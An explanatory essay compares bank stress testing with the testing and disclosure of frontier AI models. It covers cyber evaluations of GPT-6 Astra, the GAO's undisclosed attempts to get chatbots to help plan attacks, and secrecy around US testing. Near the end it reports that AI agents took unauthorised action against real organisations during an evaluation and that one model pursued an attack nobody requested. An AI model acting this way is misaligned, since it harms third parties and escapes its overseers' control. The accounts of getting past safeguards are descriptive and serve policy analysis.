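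Supervisors can also publish only part of what they find. Schuermann describes the Bank of England's exploratory scenarios, which began in 2015. The Bank uses them to learn about unfamiliar risks, not to set capital requirements, and publishes results only for the banks as a group. Feldberg and Metrick advise against disclosing much more about each bank in calm times, because an especially bad result could start a panic if a crisis were approaching.

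### Who would act on an AI result?

The Federal Reserve released the 2009 results on a Thursday after the stock market had closed, and investors repriced each listed bank's shares the next day. This mattered to the banks because many of them needed to sell shares to the same investors.

No comparable market price reflects AI safety. Google's and Meta's shares trade every day, but their prices depend mostly on other things, such as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised much of their money in private funding rounds, where prices change only occasionally. Even if every developer had a daily share price, investors might not care much about a safety result. A bank's shareholders are the first to bear its losses, but if a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients, unless a court makes the developer pay.

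Customers would care about some results. A company that lets an AI agent read its email wants to know how easily a malicious message can hijack the agent, because the company would suffer the damage. It has much less reason to switch suppliers over a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Some worrying results would even increase sales. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is dangerous, but security companies want that ability. Bank stress tests don't have this problem, because a capital shortfall doesn't make a bank more attractive to investors.

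Insurers could come closest to supplying the missing price. If they covered developers against claims for serious harm, they could charge more to a developer with a bad result, much as bond investors demand higher interest from a weak bank. But they would need a way to turn a test score into an expected cost, and they have little history of large claims to work from. They would also have nothing to insure unless developers were liable for the harm.

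Other governments could use the results to decide which models to allow in their public services or what protections to demand. Governments could also use results to favour their own developers. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The findings may well have been correct, but a government will find it easier to publish poor results for a foreign rival than for a company it wants to succeed.

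Goldstein and Leitner's argument for withholding results looks weaker for AI developers than for banks. A bad result can make a bank fail by driving away its lenders, and its failure can bring down others. An AI developer with a bad result might lose customers, but they would mostly move to its competitors. Withholding results would also let careless developers share the reputation of careful ones, leaving the careful ones with less reason to spend money on safety. Some contagion is still possible, since untested banks' shares moved almost as much as tested banks' shares when results came out, and a frightening result for one AI model could similarly make the public wary of them all.

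### Findings that help attackers

The stronger argument for secrecy in AI is that attackers can read the results too. The risk depends on how much detail is published. A would-be attacker who reads that a model gives beginners real help with a biological weapon learns which model to try, and one who reads a transcript of a tester getting past the model's safeguards also learns how to get past them. Bank results carry a different risk, since a reader who learns about a bank's bad property loans can withdraw money but cannot make the loans worse.

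Computer security researchers deal with a similar problem by reporting a flaw to the software's maker and waiting for a fix before they publish. This can work for AI too. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have combined to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and told the public only afterwards. Being able to fix a problem first makes a bad finding safer to publish, as the Treasury's money did in 2009.

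Withholding the details until the developer has fixed the problem doesn't work for every finding. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download cannot repair the copies people already have. If the problem is the information about viruses stored in the model, rather than a gap in its safeguards, there may be no quick patch. In such cases the tester might have to withhold the details for years.

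If the dangerous details are withheld, outsiders can no longer check the tester's work. A government that publishes only the word "passed" asks for the same trust as the supervisor with its list of 83 banks. One compromise is to publish each developer's overall result and show the dangerous details to a few outside reviewers with security clearance. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but at least the reviewers would not be the people who ran the test.

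### Have published ratings changed developers' conduct?

The longest record comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of the increase came from developers who gave the researchers information they had not made public before, which suggests that a public score can change what companies do. In the 2025 edition, the average fell to about 40. The researchers had changed some of the questions and companies, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the earlier improvement does not seem to have lasted. The index measures openness, and a company can become more open by publishing a document without making its models any safer.

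The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, grades developers on safety. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, in both July and December 2025. There was no obvious rush to improve between those dates, although five months is a short time and a letter grade is a crude measure.

The clearest change in conduct is OpenAI's repair of its agent, but publication did not cause it. CAISI reported the flaws privately to a company that had volunteered for the testing and had its own reasons to fix them. A developer that ignored such a report would be a better test of what publicity can do. To measure the effect of publication, researchers would need data like the bank data Ahnert and colleagues used, with regular results on dates that developers know in advance. They could then see whether the developers most likely to do badly were the ones that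 improved their safeguards beforehand.

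## How did banks contest the tests?

Banks first contested the results in private, before they were published. Supervisors showed the 19 firms their preliminary shortfalls in late April 2009. On 9 May, two days after publication, the Wall Street Journal reported that at least half of the banks had objected and that about two weeks of hard bargaining had followed. Some banks argued that the Federal Reserve had underestimated their future earnings. Others wanted credit for pending deals that would raise their capital. The talks with Wells Fargo were especially heated. Its chairman, Richard Kovacevich, had publicly called the test "asinine", and officials worried that the bank might sue.

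According to the newspaper's mostly unnamed sources, Bank of America's shortfall fell from more than $50bn to $33.9bn, and Citigroup's from about $35bn to $5.5bn. The shortfall at Fifth Third, a regional bank, fell from $2.6bn to $1.1bn.

Some of this looks worse than it was, because the $2.6bn was Fifth Third's published need at the end of 2008, before the Federal Reserve took account of first-quarter results and new capital. Bank of America's case is harder to check, because the highest figure the Federal Reserve published for it was $46.5bn. A spokesman for the bank attributed the reduction to first-quarter results and regulators' mistakes, and denied any lobbying. He may have been right, since supervisors who assess 19 firms in ten weeks will make mistakes, and the firm concerned is best placed to find them. But a bank has no reason to point out mistakes that help it, and outsiders saw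 none of the correspondence.

### The black box

Once the Federal Reserve began using its own loss models, banks had less to bargain with. A bank might project that its capital ratio would fall to 7%, learn that the Federal Reserve had projected 5.5%, and have no way to find out which loans accounted for the difference. Bankers complained that the models were a "black box".

Bernanke replied to them in a speech in April 2013. He agreed that banks should understand in general terms how the models worked, but he did not want to publish them in full. He worried that banks might stop building their own models and copy the Federal Reserve's, creating what he called a "model monoculture". If every bank assessed risk the same way, one mistake could affect them all.

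The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the tests in November 2016 and made 15 recommendations. Some of them helped the banks' case. The auditors found, for example, that the Federal Reserve had not explained its qualitative decisions well enough. They also found that it checked its component models individually but did not properly measure the uncertainty in the combined result, where small errors in several components can add up to a large one. The auditors also wanted the Federal Reserve to consider scenarios worse than any American recession since the Second World War, which the banks had not been asking for.

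In the same year the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group whose members come largely from finance and universities, argued that the secrecy was illegal. It said the models worked as binding rules, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to publish in draft and open to comment. Banks took this argument to court eight years later.

The Federal Reserve conceded part of the point in December 2017, when it asked the public how much it should disclose. It accepted that disclosure would make the test more credible and help academics find errors. But it also listed three risks: the monoculture Bernanke had warned about, banks changing their businesses to do better in the test without becoming safer, and banks all buying the same assets.

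In February 2019, the Federal Reserve adopted a compromise. It would publish fuller descriptions of its models, including their most important variables, along with the loss rates the models produced for certain groups of loans, and made-up loan portfolios with the losses the models projected for them. A bank could run these portfolios through its own model to see whether its projections were more optimistic than the Federal Reserve's, but it still could not calculate its own test result.

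### Asking for a second look

Since 2020, banks have been able to ask the Federal Reserve's board to reconsider their stress capital buffers. Five banks, including Goldman Sachs, asked in the first year, and the board turned them all down.

Goldman Sachs tried again in 2024, when the test would have raised its buffer from 5.5% to 6.4%. It gave the Federal Reserve more information about some of its past expenses, and the board reduced the new buffer to 6.2%. That lowered the bank's required capital by $200m for every $100bn of risk-weighted assets, or about $1.4bn in all. A year later Morgan Stanley won a larger reduction, from 5.1% to 4.3%.

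These cases may be evidence that the appeals process works, since it corrected the treatment of two banks. They may also be evidence that the test contained errors worth billions of dollars in required capital, which the Federal Reserve might never have noticed if the banks had not complained. The banks' trade groups took the second view and asked how anyone could appeal effectively without knowing the standards. The process was also a poor way to challenge the models themselves, because a bank could hardly dispute equations it had not seen, though it could show that the Federal Reserve had misread its expenses.

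### The lawsuit of 24 December 2024

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced plans to seek public comment on its models and scenarios and to propose averaging results over two years. Five trade groups sued it the next day in a federal court in Ohio. They were the Bank Policy Institute (which represents large banks), the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Ohio Bankers League.

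The trade groups sued even though they had welcomed the announcement and said it might resolve some or all of their complaints. The Federal Reserve had so far only promised to change, and the groups' deadline to challenge some of the 2019 decisions was February 2025. In the Bank Policy Institute's *Complaint* (2024), they say they are suing to preserve their legal rights in the meantime.

The groups wanted the Federal Reserve to follow the law when it designed stress tests. They said they did not oppose the tests, or even their use to set capital buffers. The buffer has legal force because a bank that falls into it faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. The groups argued that the models and the scenario were legally binding rules too, because they determine the buffer. An agency normally has to publish a draft of such a rule, invite comments, and answer the significant ones when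 it issues the final version.

Suppose the Federal Reserve changes its equation for credit card losses, and this raises a bank's buffer from 3% to 4%. If the bank has $100bn of risk-weighted assets, it needs another $1bn of capital. Raising the fixed minimum from 4.5% to 5.5% would have had the same effect on this bank, but the Federal Reserve would have had to propose that change first and listen to objections.

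The groups also claimed that the government may not enforce secret standards, because both the Act and the constitutional right to due process entitle people to know the rules that bind them. Finally, they claimed that the Federal Reserve had acted arbitrarily in 2019 and 2020 by failing to properly answer requests for more disclosure.

Their best example of secrecy was operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, cyber attacks and lawsuits. These losses made up 22% of all projected losses in 2024 and about 25% in 2023. The Federal Reserve published only the total for all banks, so a bank couldn't see its own projected loss or how the Federal Reserve had calculated it.

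They also complained that the test was too volatile. In the 2018 scenario the yield on ten-year government bonds stayed the same, while in the 2019 scenario it fell by about 2.2 percentage points. Falling yields make a bank's bonds more valuable, so the same bank could do much better in one year than in the other. The groups argued that banks held spare capital to guard against such swings and so had less to lend.

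The groups' objection is fair mainly because each new result also changes how much capital a bank must hold. It is a weaker objection to the test itself, because supervisors have to change the scenario to find different weaknesses, and some banks' results will then change a lot. Scenarios with falling rates, for example, would have hidden Silicon Valley Bank's biggest risk.

### The Supreme Court's part in it

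The Federal Reserve gave way before anyone had sued, citing an "evolving legal landscape" in its announcement. Two Supreme Court decisions from June 2024 had done much to change that landscape.

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* the Supreme Court overturned the 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted the responsible agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* the court blocked an air pollution rule because the agency had probably not given a reasoned answer to an important comment. The trade groups repeatedly cited *Ohio*. In 2020 the Federal Reserve had responded to requests for its models by noting that its testing method was not part of the proposal, and the groups argued that this was not an answer.

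The Federal Reserve could have responded that Congress had required it to publish a summary of the results and had not mentioned the models. It could also have argued that a buffer is a judgement about one bank, more like an examiner's finding than a general rule. But the Fed applies the same equations to every bank, which weakens the comparison with an examiner.

Governor Michael Barr says that the board made its announcement in anticipation of the lawsuit. Bowman, who succeeded him as vice chair for supervision in 2025, sided with the banks but agreed that the expected lawsuit had prompted the announcement. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes her as disappointed that the board acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". The case was then on hold while the Federal Reserve rewrote its rules.

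### Averaging two years

In April 2025, the Federal Reserve made its first proposal, which was to average each bank's last two results when setting the buffer. New buffers would take effect on 1 January instead of 1 October, giving banks three more months to adjust. Smaller banks that take the test every other year would have their results averaged only if they volunteered for the test in between, according to National Mortgage News' *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*.

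Averaging makes the buffer steadier but slower to respond. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in the test every year, until the bank buys riskier assets and the fall grows to 5 points. Under the old rule, the test's contribution to the bank's next buffer would rise to 5 points. With averaging, the contribution would be 4 points in the first year and 5 in the second, so for a year the bank would hold too little capital for its risks. A bank that became safer would also wait an extra year for the full reduction in its buffer.

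Barr cast the only vote against the planned changes. In *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (Barr, 2025), he warned that they would turn the test into "an ossified exercise that will provide false comfort". He had run bank supervision at the Federal Reserve until February 2025 and had been at the Treasury during the 2009 test.

### Handing out the questions

Barr made his full case that September in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). He argued that the banks' demand for transparency was misleading, because the Federal Reserve already told them a good deal about its methods and phased in important model changes over two years. Publishing everything, he said, would be like handing out exam questions in advance, when banks can't know beforehand what a real crisis will bring.

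Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams studied the same choice mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). In their analysis, a bank that knows the supervisor's model will game it, but a bank that doesn't know it may avoid lending that would benefit the economy, for fear of failing the test.

A simple example shows both problems. A bank has $5bn of capital above its minimum and wants to lend to a new kind of borrower. The supervisor's model assumes that either 5% or 15% of these loans will be lost in a recession, and the bank doesn't know which. To be sure of passing, it can lend at most:

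$5bn ÷ 0.15 = about $33bn

If the supervisor reveals that the figure is 5%, the bank can lend:

$5bn ÷ 0.05 = $100bn

If the true loss rate is also 5%, secrecy would have prevented $67bn of safe lending. But if the model is wrong and the true rate is 15%, publication has led the bank to make loans that will lose $15bn when it can spare only $5bn.

A supervisor can make banks less cautious without revealing anything, by making the test easier to pass. With $10bn to spare instead of $5bn, the bank in the example would lend $67bn. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can still be worthwhile, for instance when a capital shortfall would do little harm. The right amount of secrecy also depends partly on how good the model is, because banks gain less from gaming a better model and publishing it therefore does less harm.

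The trade groups made a version of this point in their complaint. They wrote that if a bank can improve its result without becoming safer, the model is at fault, and experts could help fix it if allowed to see it. They added that supervisors could deal with any remaining gaming, and that the government should be pleased when people learn a legal standard and adjust to it.

Barr's main example of gaming is the "macro hedge", a short-term contract that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. Some banks began using these contracts in the late 2010s. They were cheap because investors thought such a deep recession was very unlikely. To take invented numbers, a bank might pay $20m for a three-month contract that paid $1bn if share prices halved. The bank could count on that $1bn in the hypothetical recession. In a real recession, it would have to keep renewing the contract at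 a price that soared as the recession got worse. Barr says these hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

Banks gamed the tests this way while the models were still secret, and they needed only a rough idea of the scenario, so secrecy evidently doesn't stop gaming. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem, as the trade groups would expect, but a large, unusual contract is fairly easy to spot. If a bank that has read the equations gradually makes more of the loans whose risk the equations understate, that will look like ordinary business.

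### Whose mistakes get corrected?

The trade groups' strongest practical argument is that outsiders find errors. OFHEO's published model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac counts against this argument, because it went out of date even though outsiders could read every equation. Barr cites it as a warning against putting every change through a slow public procedure.

He also expects the corrections to go mostly one way, because banks will object to the parts of a model that overstate their losses and keep quiet about the parts that understate them. For example, a model might have ten mistakes, each of which moves the average bank's projected capital ratio by 0.1 percentage points. Five are too harsh and five too lenient, so they cancel out. The banks report the five harsh ones, and the Federal Reserve rightly fixes them all. The model now has half as many mistakes, but it overstates the average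 bank's capital ratio by half a percentage point.

Academics and consumer groups can also comment, and some will argue that the models are too lenient. But they have less money at stake than the banks and don't have the banks' loan data.

The two sides expect lower volatility to have much the same effect, but they disagree about whether that effect is good. Banks hold some capital above their requirement in case the requirement rises. The trade groups say a more predictable test would let banks use this extra capital for lending. Barr also thinks banks would hold less of it, but he thinks this would leave them less protected in a crisis. If banks hold the extra capital only because the test is unpredictable, they could probably lend more of it without much harm, but it would absorb losses in a recession whatever their reason for holding it.

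Bernanke worried about a monoculture in banks' models, and Barr extended that worry to their assets. If the published equation for warehouse loans, say, shows small losses, every bank has a reason to make more of those loans. A mistake in that equation could then do more damage than if each bank had made a different mistake. No one has measured how strong this effect would be.

Barr proposed instead that the Federal Reserve stop using the test to set capital requirements, much as Tarullo had suggested the year before. Most banks would keep a fixed buffer of 2.5%. The largest trading banks would need more, probably through a separate charge on their trading business, and the Federal Reserve could order an individual bank to hold extra capital in exceptional cases. Because the test results would no longer bind anyone, the legal reason for publishing the models would disappear. Barr admits that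 the requirements would match each bank's risks less closely.

The history gives his proposal some support. Before 2020, banks had complained that the annual review was unpredictable and separate from the ordinary capital rules. According to Barr, the Federal Reserve created the stress capital buffer partly to address these complaints. The buffer turned the test result directly into a capital requirement, which also gave the banks their best legal argument for seeing the models.

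### The models come out

A month later, on 24 October 2025, the board instead published the models and proposed to make consultation permanent. According to KPMG (2025), it planned to publish full documentation of the models by 15 May each year and allow at least 30 days for comments on each draft scenario. The Federal Reserve would also have to consult the public before making any material change to a model. It extended the deadline for comments on the models to 21 February 2026 because there was so much to read (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026).

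Barr (2025) objected on ten grounds in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. One was that the board had published the models while still asking whether it should. If the comments persuaded the board that the drawbacks were too great, it could not undo the disclosure.

He also thought the models had become more lenient. The new versions for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or about $115bn of capital across the banks. Among other changes, mortgage losses would no longer vary by region, and losses from operational risk would no longer depend on how bad the recession was.

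The Federal Reserve answered that a new revenue model, which projected less income, would largely cancel this out. Barr doubted that the offset would last. The model would use the banking industry's own estimates of its expenses and of noninterest income, such as fees, so banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic over time. If he is right, the Federal Reserve has made the supervisory test a little more like the firm-run one. He also pointed out that the Federal Reserve expected more gaming but had not tried to estimate how much.

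Barr thought the board's decision in February 2026 to freeze the buffers until 2027 was already the stagnation he had predicted. He voted against leaving requirements at "outdated levels" when the 2026 test would show banks' latest risks (Barr 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*). He also voted against releasing the scenarios, because the board had made some model changes that weakened the test and left out others that would have kept it realistic. A lawsuit about how the Federal Reserve sets capital requirements had helped to stop it updating them, though a one-year freeze during a change of system doesn't prove that the models will stagnate for good.

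Barr also voted against the final rules of September 2026, which were largely the same as the proposals, according to TNOnline. The rules settled which models the Federal Reserve will use in 2027. It will not start averaging results until 2028, so that the average includes only results from models on which the public has commented. The Federal Reserve does not expect the changes to materially affect total required capital, which contradicts Barr's forecast. The buffers over the next few years should give some idea of who was right.

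On 3 December the trade groups told the Ohio court that they were dropping the case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). They had won most of what they wanted without a judgment. No court has therefore decided whether a stress test model counts as a rule, and a future board that wanted to make the models secret again would face the same legal risk.

### Who controls the design?

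In 2009 the chairman of Wells Fargo thought the stress tests were asinine. By 2024 Wells Fargo or its main subsidiary belonged to four of the five groups that told a court they supported stress tests and the capital buffers based on them. The banks' argument had shifted from whether supervisors should test them to who should have a say in writing the test.

The Federal Reserve still makes the final decision, but it now has to show the banks its drafts every year and hear their objections. It is too early to know how much influence this gives them. The final 2026 scenario was about as severe as the draft, so the first round of comments did not obviously soften it. However, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two provisions of the final rules came from public comments.

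中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), a short Chinese news report on the end of the lawsuit, says the trade groups still want the Federal Reserve to refine its model of noninterest income, including how it treats credit card rewards, investment banking and wealth management. Barr had warned that the banks' own estimates would gradually enter this part of the test.

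## Who tests frontier AI developers now, and what is published?

Governments are testing more AI models each year, but developers still do most of the testing. Government testers rarely set a pass mark or attach consequences to the results.

The five parts of a bank test have rough counterparts in AI. The scenario is the task and the conditions under which the model attempts it, such as breaking into a simulated company network. The data come from access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The counterpart of the loss model is a method of scoring what the AI model did and judging how much harm that ability could cause. The pass mark is a level of ability or of protection, and the consequence might be a delayed release or stronger safeguards.

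### Developers' own tests

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it gave the model the highest cybersecurity rating in its safety framework, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach that level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws and write working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

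OpenAI also chose the evidence. It first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must write attacks for known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one attack it used two flaws it had discovered itself.

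The threshold has no number, unlike the pass mark that Zions missed in 2014. OpenAI has to judge how many systems count as "many", and how much it can infer about the rest from 20 flaws in one browser component. Another company could reasonably give the same results the lower rating.

OpenAI chose the more alarming rating, which is the opposite of what the German banks did with their default estimates. This is some evidence of candour, but weaker evidence than a bank admitting to a capital shortfall would be, because security companies can also take a high cyber rating as a sign that the model is unusually good at work they will pay for. OpenAI also decided whether its new protections were strong enough for it to release the model anyway, and that decision had more money at stake.

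Developers can also revise what they publish. OpenAI keeps a log of changes to Astra's system card, and on 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Updates like this are useful, but unlike a bank's result, which describes its balance sheet on one date, a system card describes a product that the company keeps changing after the tests.

Anthropic works similarly. It sets thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in September 2026 it published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Because each company sets its own thresholds and picks its own tests, a reader can't compare the two cards the way an investor could compare Citigroup's results with Bank of America's in 2009.

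Private testers fill a little of this gap. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran Astra on its own tasks, which involve attacking real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra improved a great deal at every level except the last. It did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the labels are evidently only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. The same model scored 100% on one test and 0% on the top level of another, so whoever picks the test has a lot of influence over the headline result. A private tester usually needs the developer's goodwill to see a model before release, a position a bit like that of the credit rating agencies before 2008.

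### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the public body whose work looks most like a supervisory stress test. It writes and runs its own scenarios and publishes many of the results with the models named. Developers voluntarily give it access to their models, often before launch.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, is a good example. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A model started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to steal an administrator's credential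 from the research section. AISI gave it that goal and no hints. In earlier tests AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find, but this time it had not.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still get through twelve runs without a failure about once in 20 tries:

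0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The true rate on this network is probably above 78%, high enough to settle most arguments about whether the model can do it.

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy scenario and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An AI tester may have to replace a scenario after one use, whereas a bank supervisor can reuse a severe recession scenario for years.

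Most of AISI's caveats suggest that a real company would be harder to attack. The simulated network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it, and AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. AISI had also set up a router wrongly, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. It still called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, because a bigger budget or better tools might have helped the models do more. This seems right about the models' general ability. It is less convincing for Zero Energy itself, because AISI's disclosure of the router mistake lets readers see that some runs might have failed if the models had started where AISI intended.

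The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's own rating, because both formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. One simulated network falls well short of "many" real systems, but the evidence does come from a tester that does not sell the model.

AISI set no pass mark, and it cannot require OpenAI to act. The advice that followed was addressed to British organisations rather than to OpenAI. The National Cyber Security Centre told them to reassess their defences and to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. By then OpenAI had been selling GPT-6 Astra for almost three months. AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards off, so the report doesn't measure how well those safeguards protect the public.

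Some of AISI's reports allow comparisons between developers. On The Last Ones, an easier simulated attack with 32 steps, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. AISI also ran OpenAI models on the same network. For Zero Energy, it has published results only for OpenAI, though it expects to test other companies' models. A reader in December 2026 therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or were just tested first. In 2009, by contrast, supervisors released all 19 banks' results on the same afternoon.

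AISI also chooses which tests to write up, whereas the Federal Reserve must publish results for every bank it tests. If AISI has published nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether the model did well, did badly, or was never tested.

AISI has also published its own failures. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack that nobody had asked for. Bank supervisors have not faced this risk, because the recessions in their stress tests are hypothetical.

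### What is secret in the United States?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary testing agreements with five developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as new partners, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, which renegotiated their 2024 agreements. CAISI can test all five developers' models before and after release.

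Few of the results are public. In 2024, under an earlier name, CAISI published joint evaluations with AISI of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later ones include the DeepSeek evaluation and a joint evaluation with AISI in July 2026 of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which trailed the leading American models on cyber ability. CAISI chooses which results to publish, and without seeing the rest, outsiders can't tell whether it withholds those that look bad for American companies.

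In October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, ran a two-day exercise in which about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards, but the agency never published the report. People familiar with it said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former staff member said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. The agency declined to comment, so these accounts give only one side.

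On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up another kind of testing. It directs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The testing method is therefore classified, but the order does not classify every result. It also does not stop CAISI from publishing its own evaluations, and CAISI published its report on Kimi K3 a month later.

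In practice the difference may be small. The order doesn't require anyone to publish a result, and officials may find it hard to release a score from a classified test without revealing something about the test. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so this process excludes biological weapons, for example.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, applies a threshold to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". It is an entry criterion, like the $100bn of assets that put a bank into the 2009 test, rather than a pass mark. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, would have allowed 90 days. The order explicitly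 rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

The rules for taking part are in a separate voluntary framework, which the administration said it had finished by its deadline at the start of August. The order doesn't classify this framework, but the White House would not reveal its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said that something could be unclassified without the government wanting to "broadcast" it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found that there were no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told her he objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

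A developer would find it harder than the banks did to challenge this secrecy in court, because it can refuse to join the scheme. In practice, though, it may not be entirely free to refuse. In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which, according to Forlini, effectively took them off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials on their security. That is a harsher penalty than anything the Federal Reserve did to Citigroup in 2014, and other developers had no public pass mark they could have used to avoid the same treatment.

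### Four chatbots tested without warning

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor that reviewed the bank stress tests in 2016, posed as ordinary users and tried to get chatbots to help plan attacks. They did not tell the developers about the tests. GAO published its report on 18 November.

The GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were widely used. MeriTalk reports that the GAO randomly assigned two of them to a scenario with a bomb and mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted to some extent, for example by refusing requests or suspending an account. Investigators got past the safeguards every time and obtained usable information from each chatbot within 12 hours of testing. After consulting outside experts and visiting sites, they judged the resulting plans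 largely viable, although some contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

The GAO named the four platforms but not which of them produced which plan. It also withheld the prompts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that safety was the reason for withholding the prompts, which is hard to argue with. A statistical reason for leaving out the names is that the GAO tested each chatbot only once. Suppose each one gives way in only half of such attempts. The chance that all four give way in a single round is still:

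0.5⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%

Four failures out of four are fairly good evidence that chatbots' safeguards in general were weak, but almost no evidence of which chatbot was weakest. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results did not support comparisons between platforms.

The drawback is that no company has to answer for its own result. The report names four developers on its cover but none in its detailed findings, so each can suggest that the worst plan came from another company's product. The GAO could have avoided this by running, say, 20 attempts on each platform in both scenarios and publishing only how often each platform's safeguards failed. That would have needed more time and staff, but it would have allowed a fair comparison without revealing any prompts.

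According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but had not made one. This is a serious gap, because a chatbot adds little danger if anyone could put together the same plan with a search engine. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators already knew.

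OpenAI also gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 of the responses and reported more refusals and safer answers. A public auditor found the original problem, but nobody outside OpenAI has verified the reported improvement.

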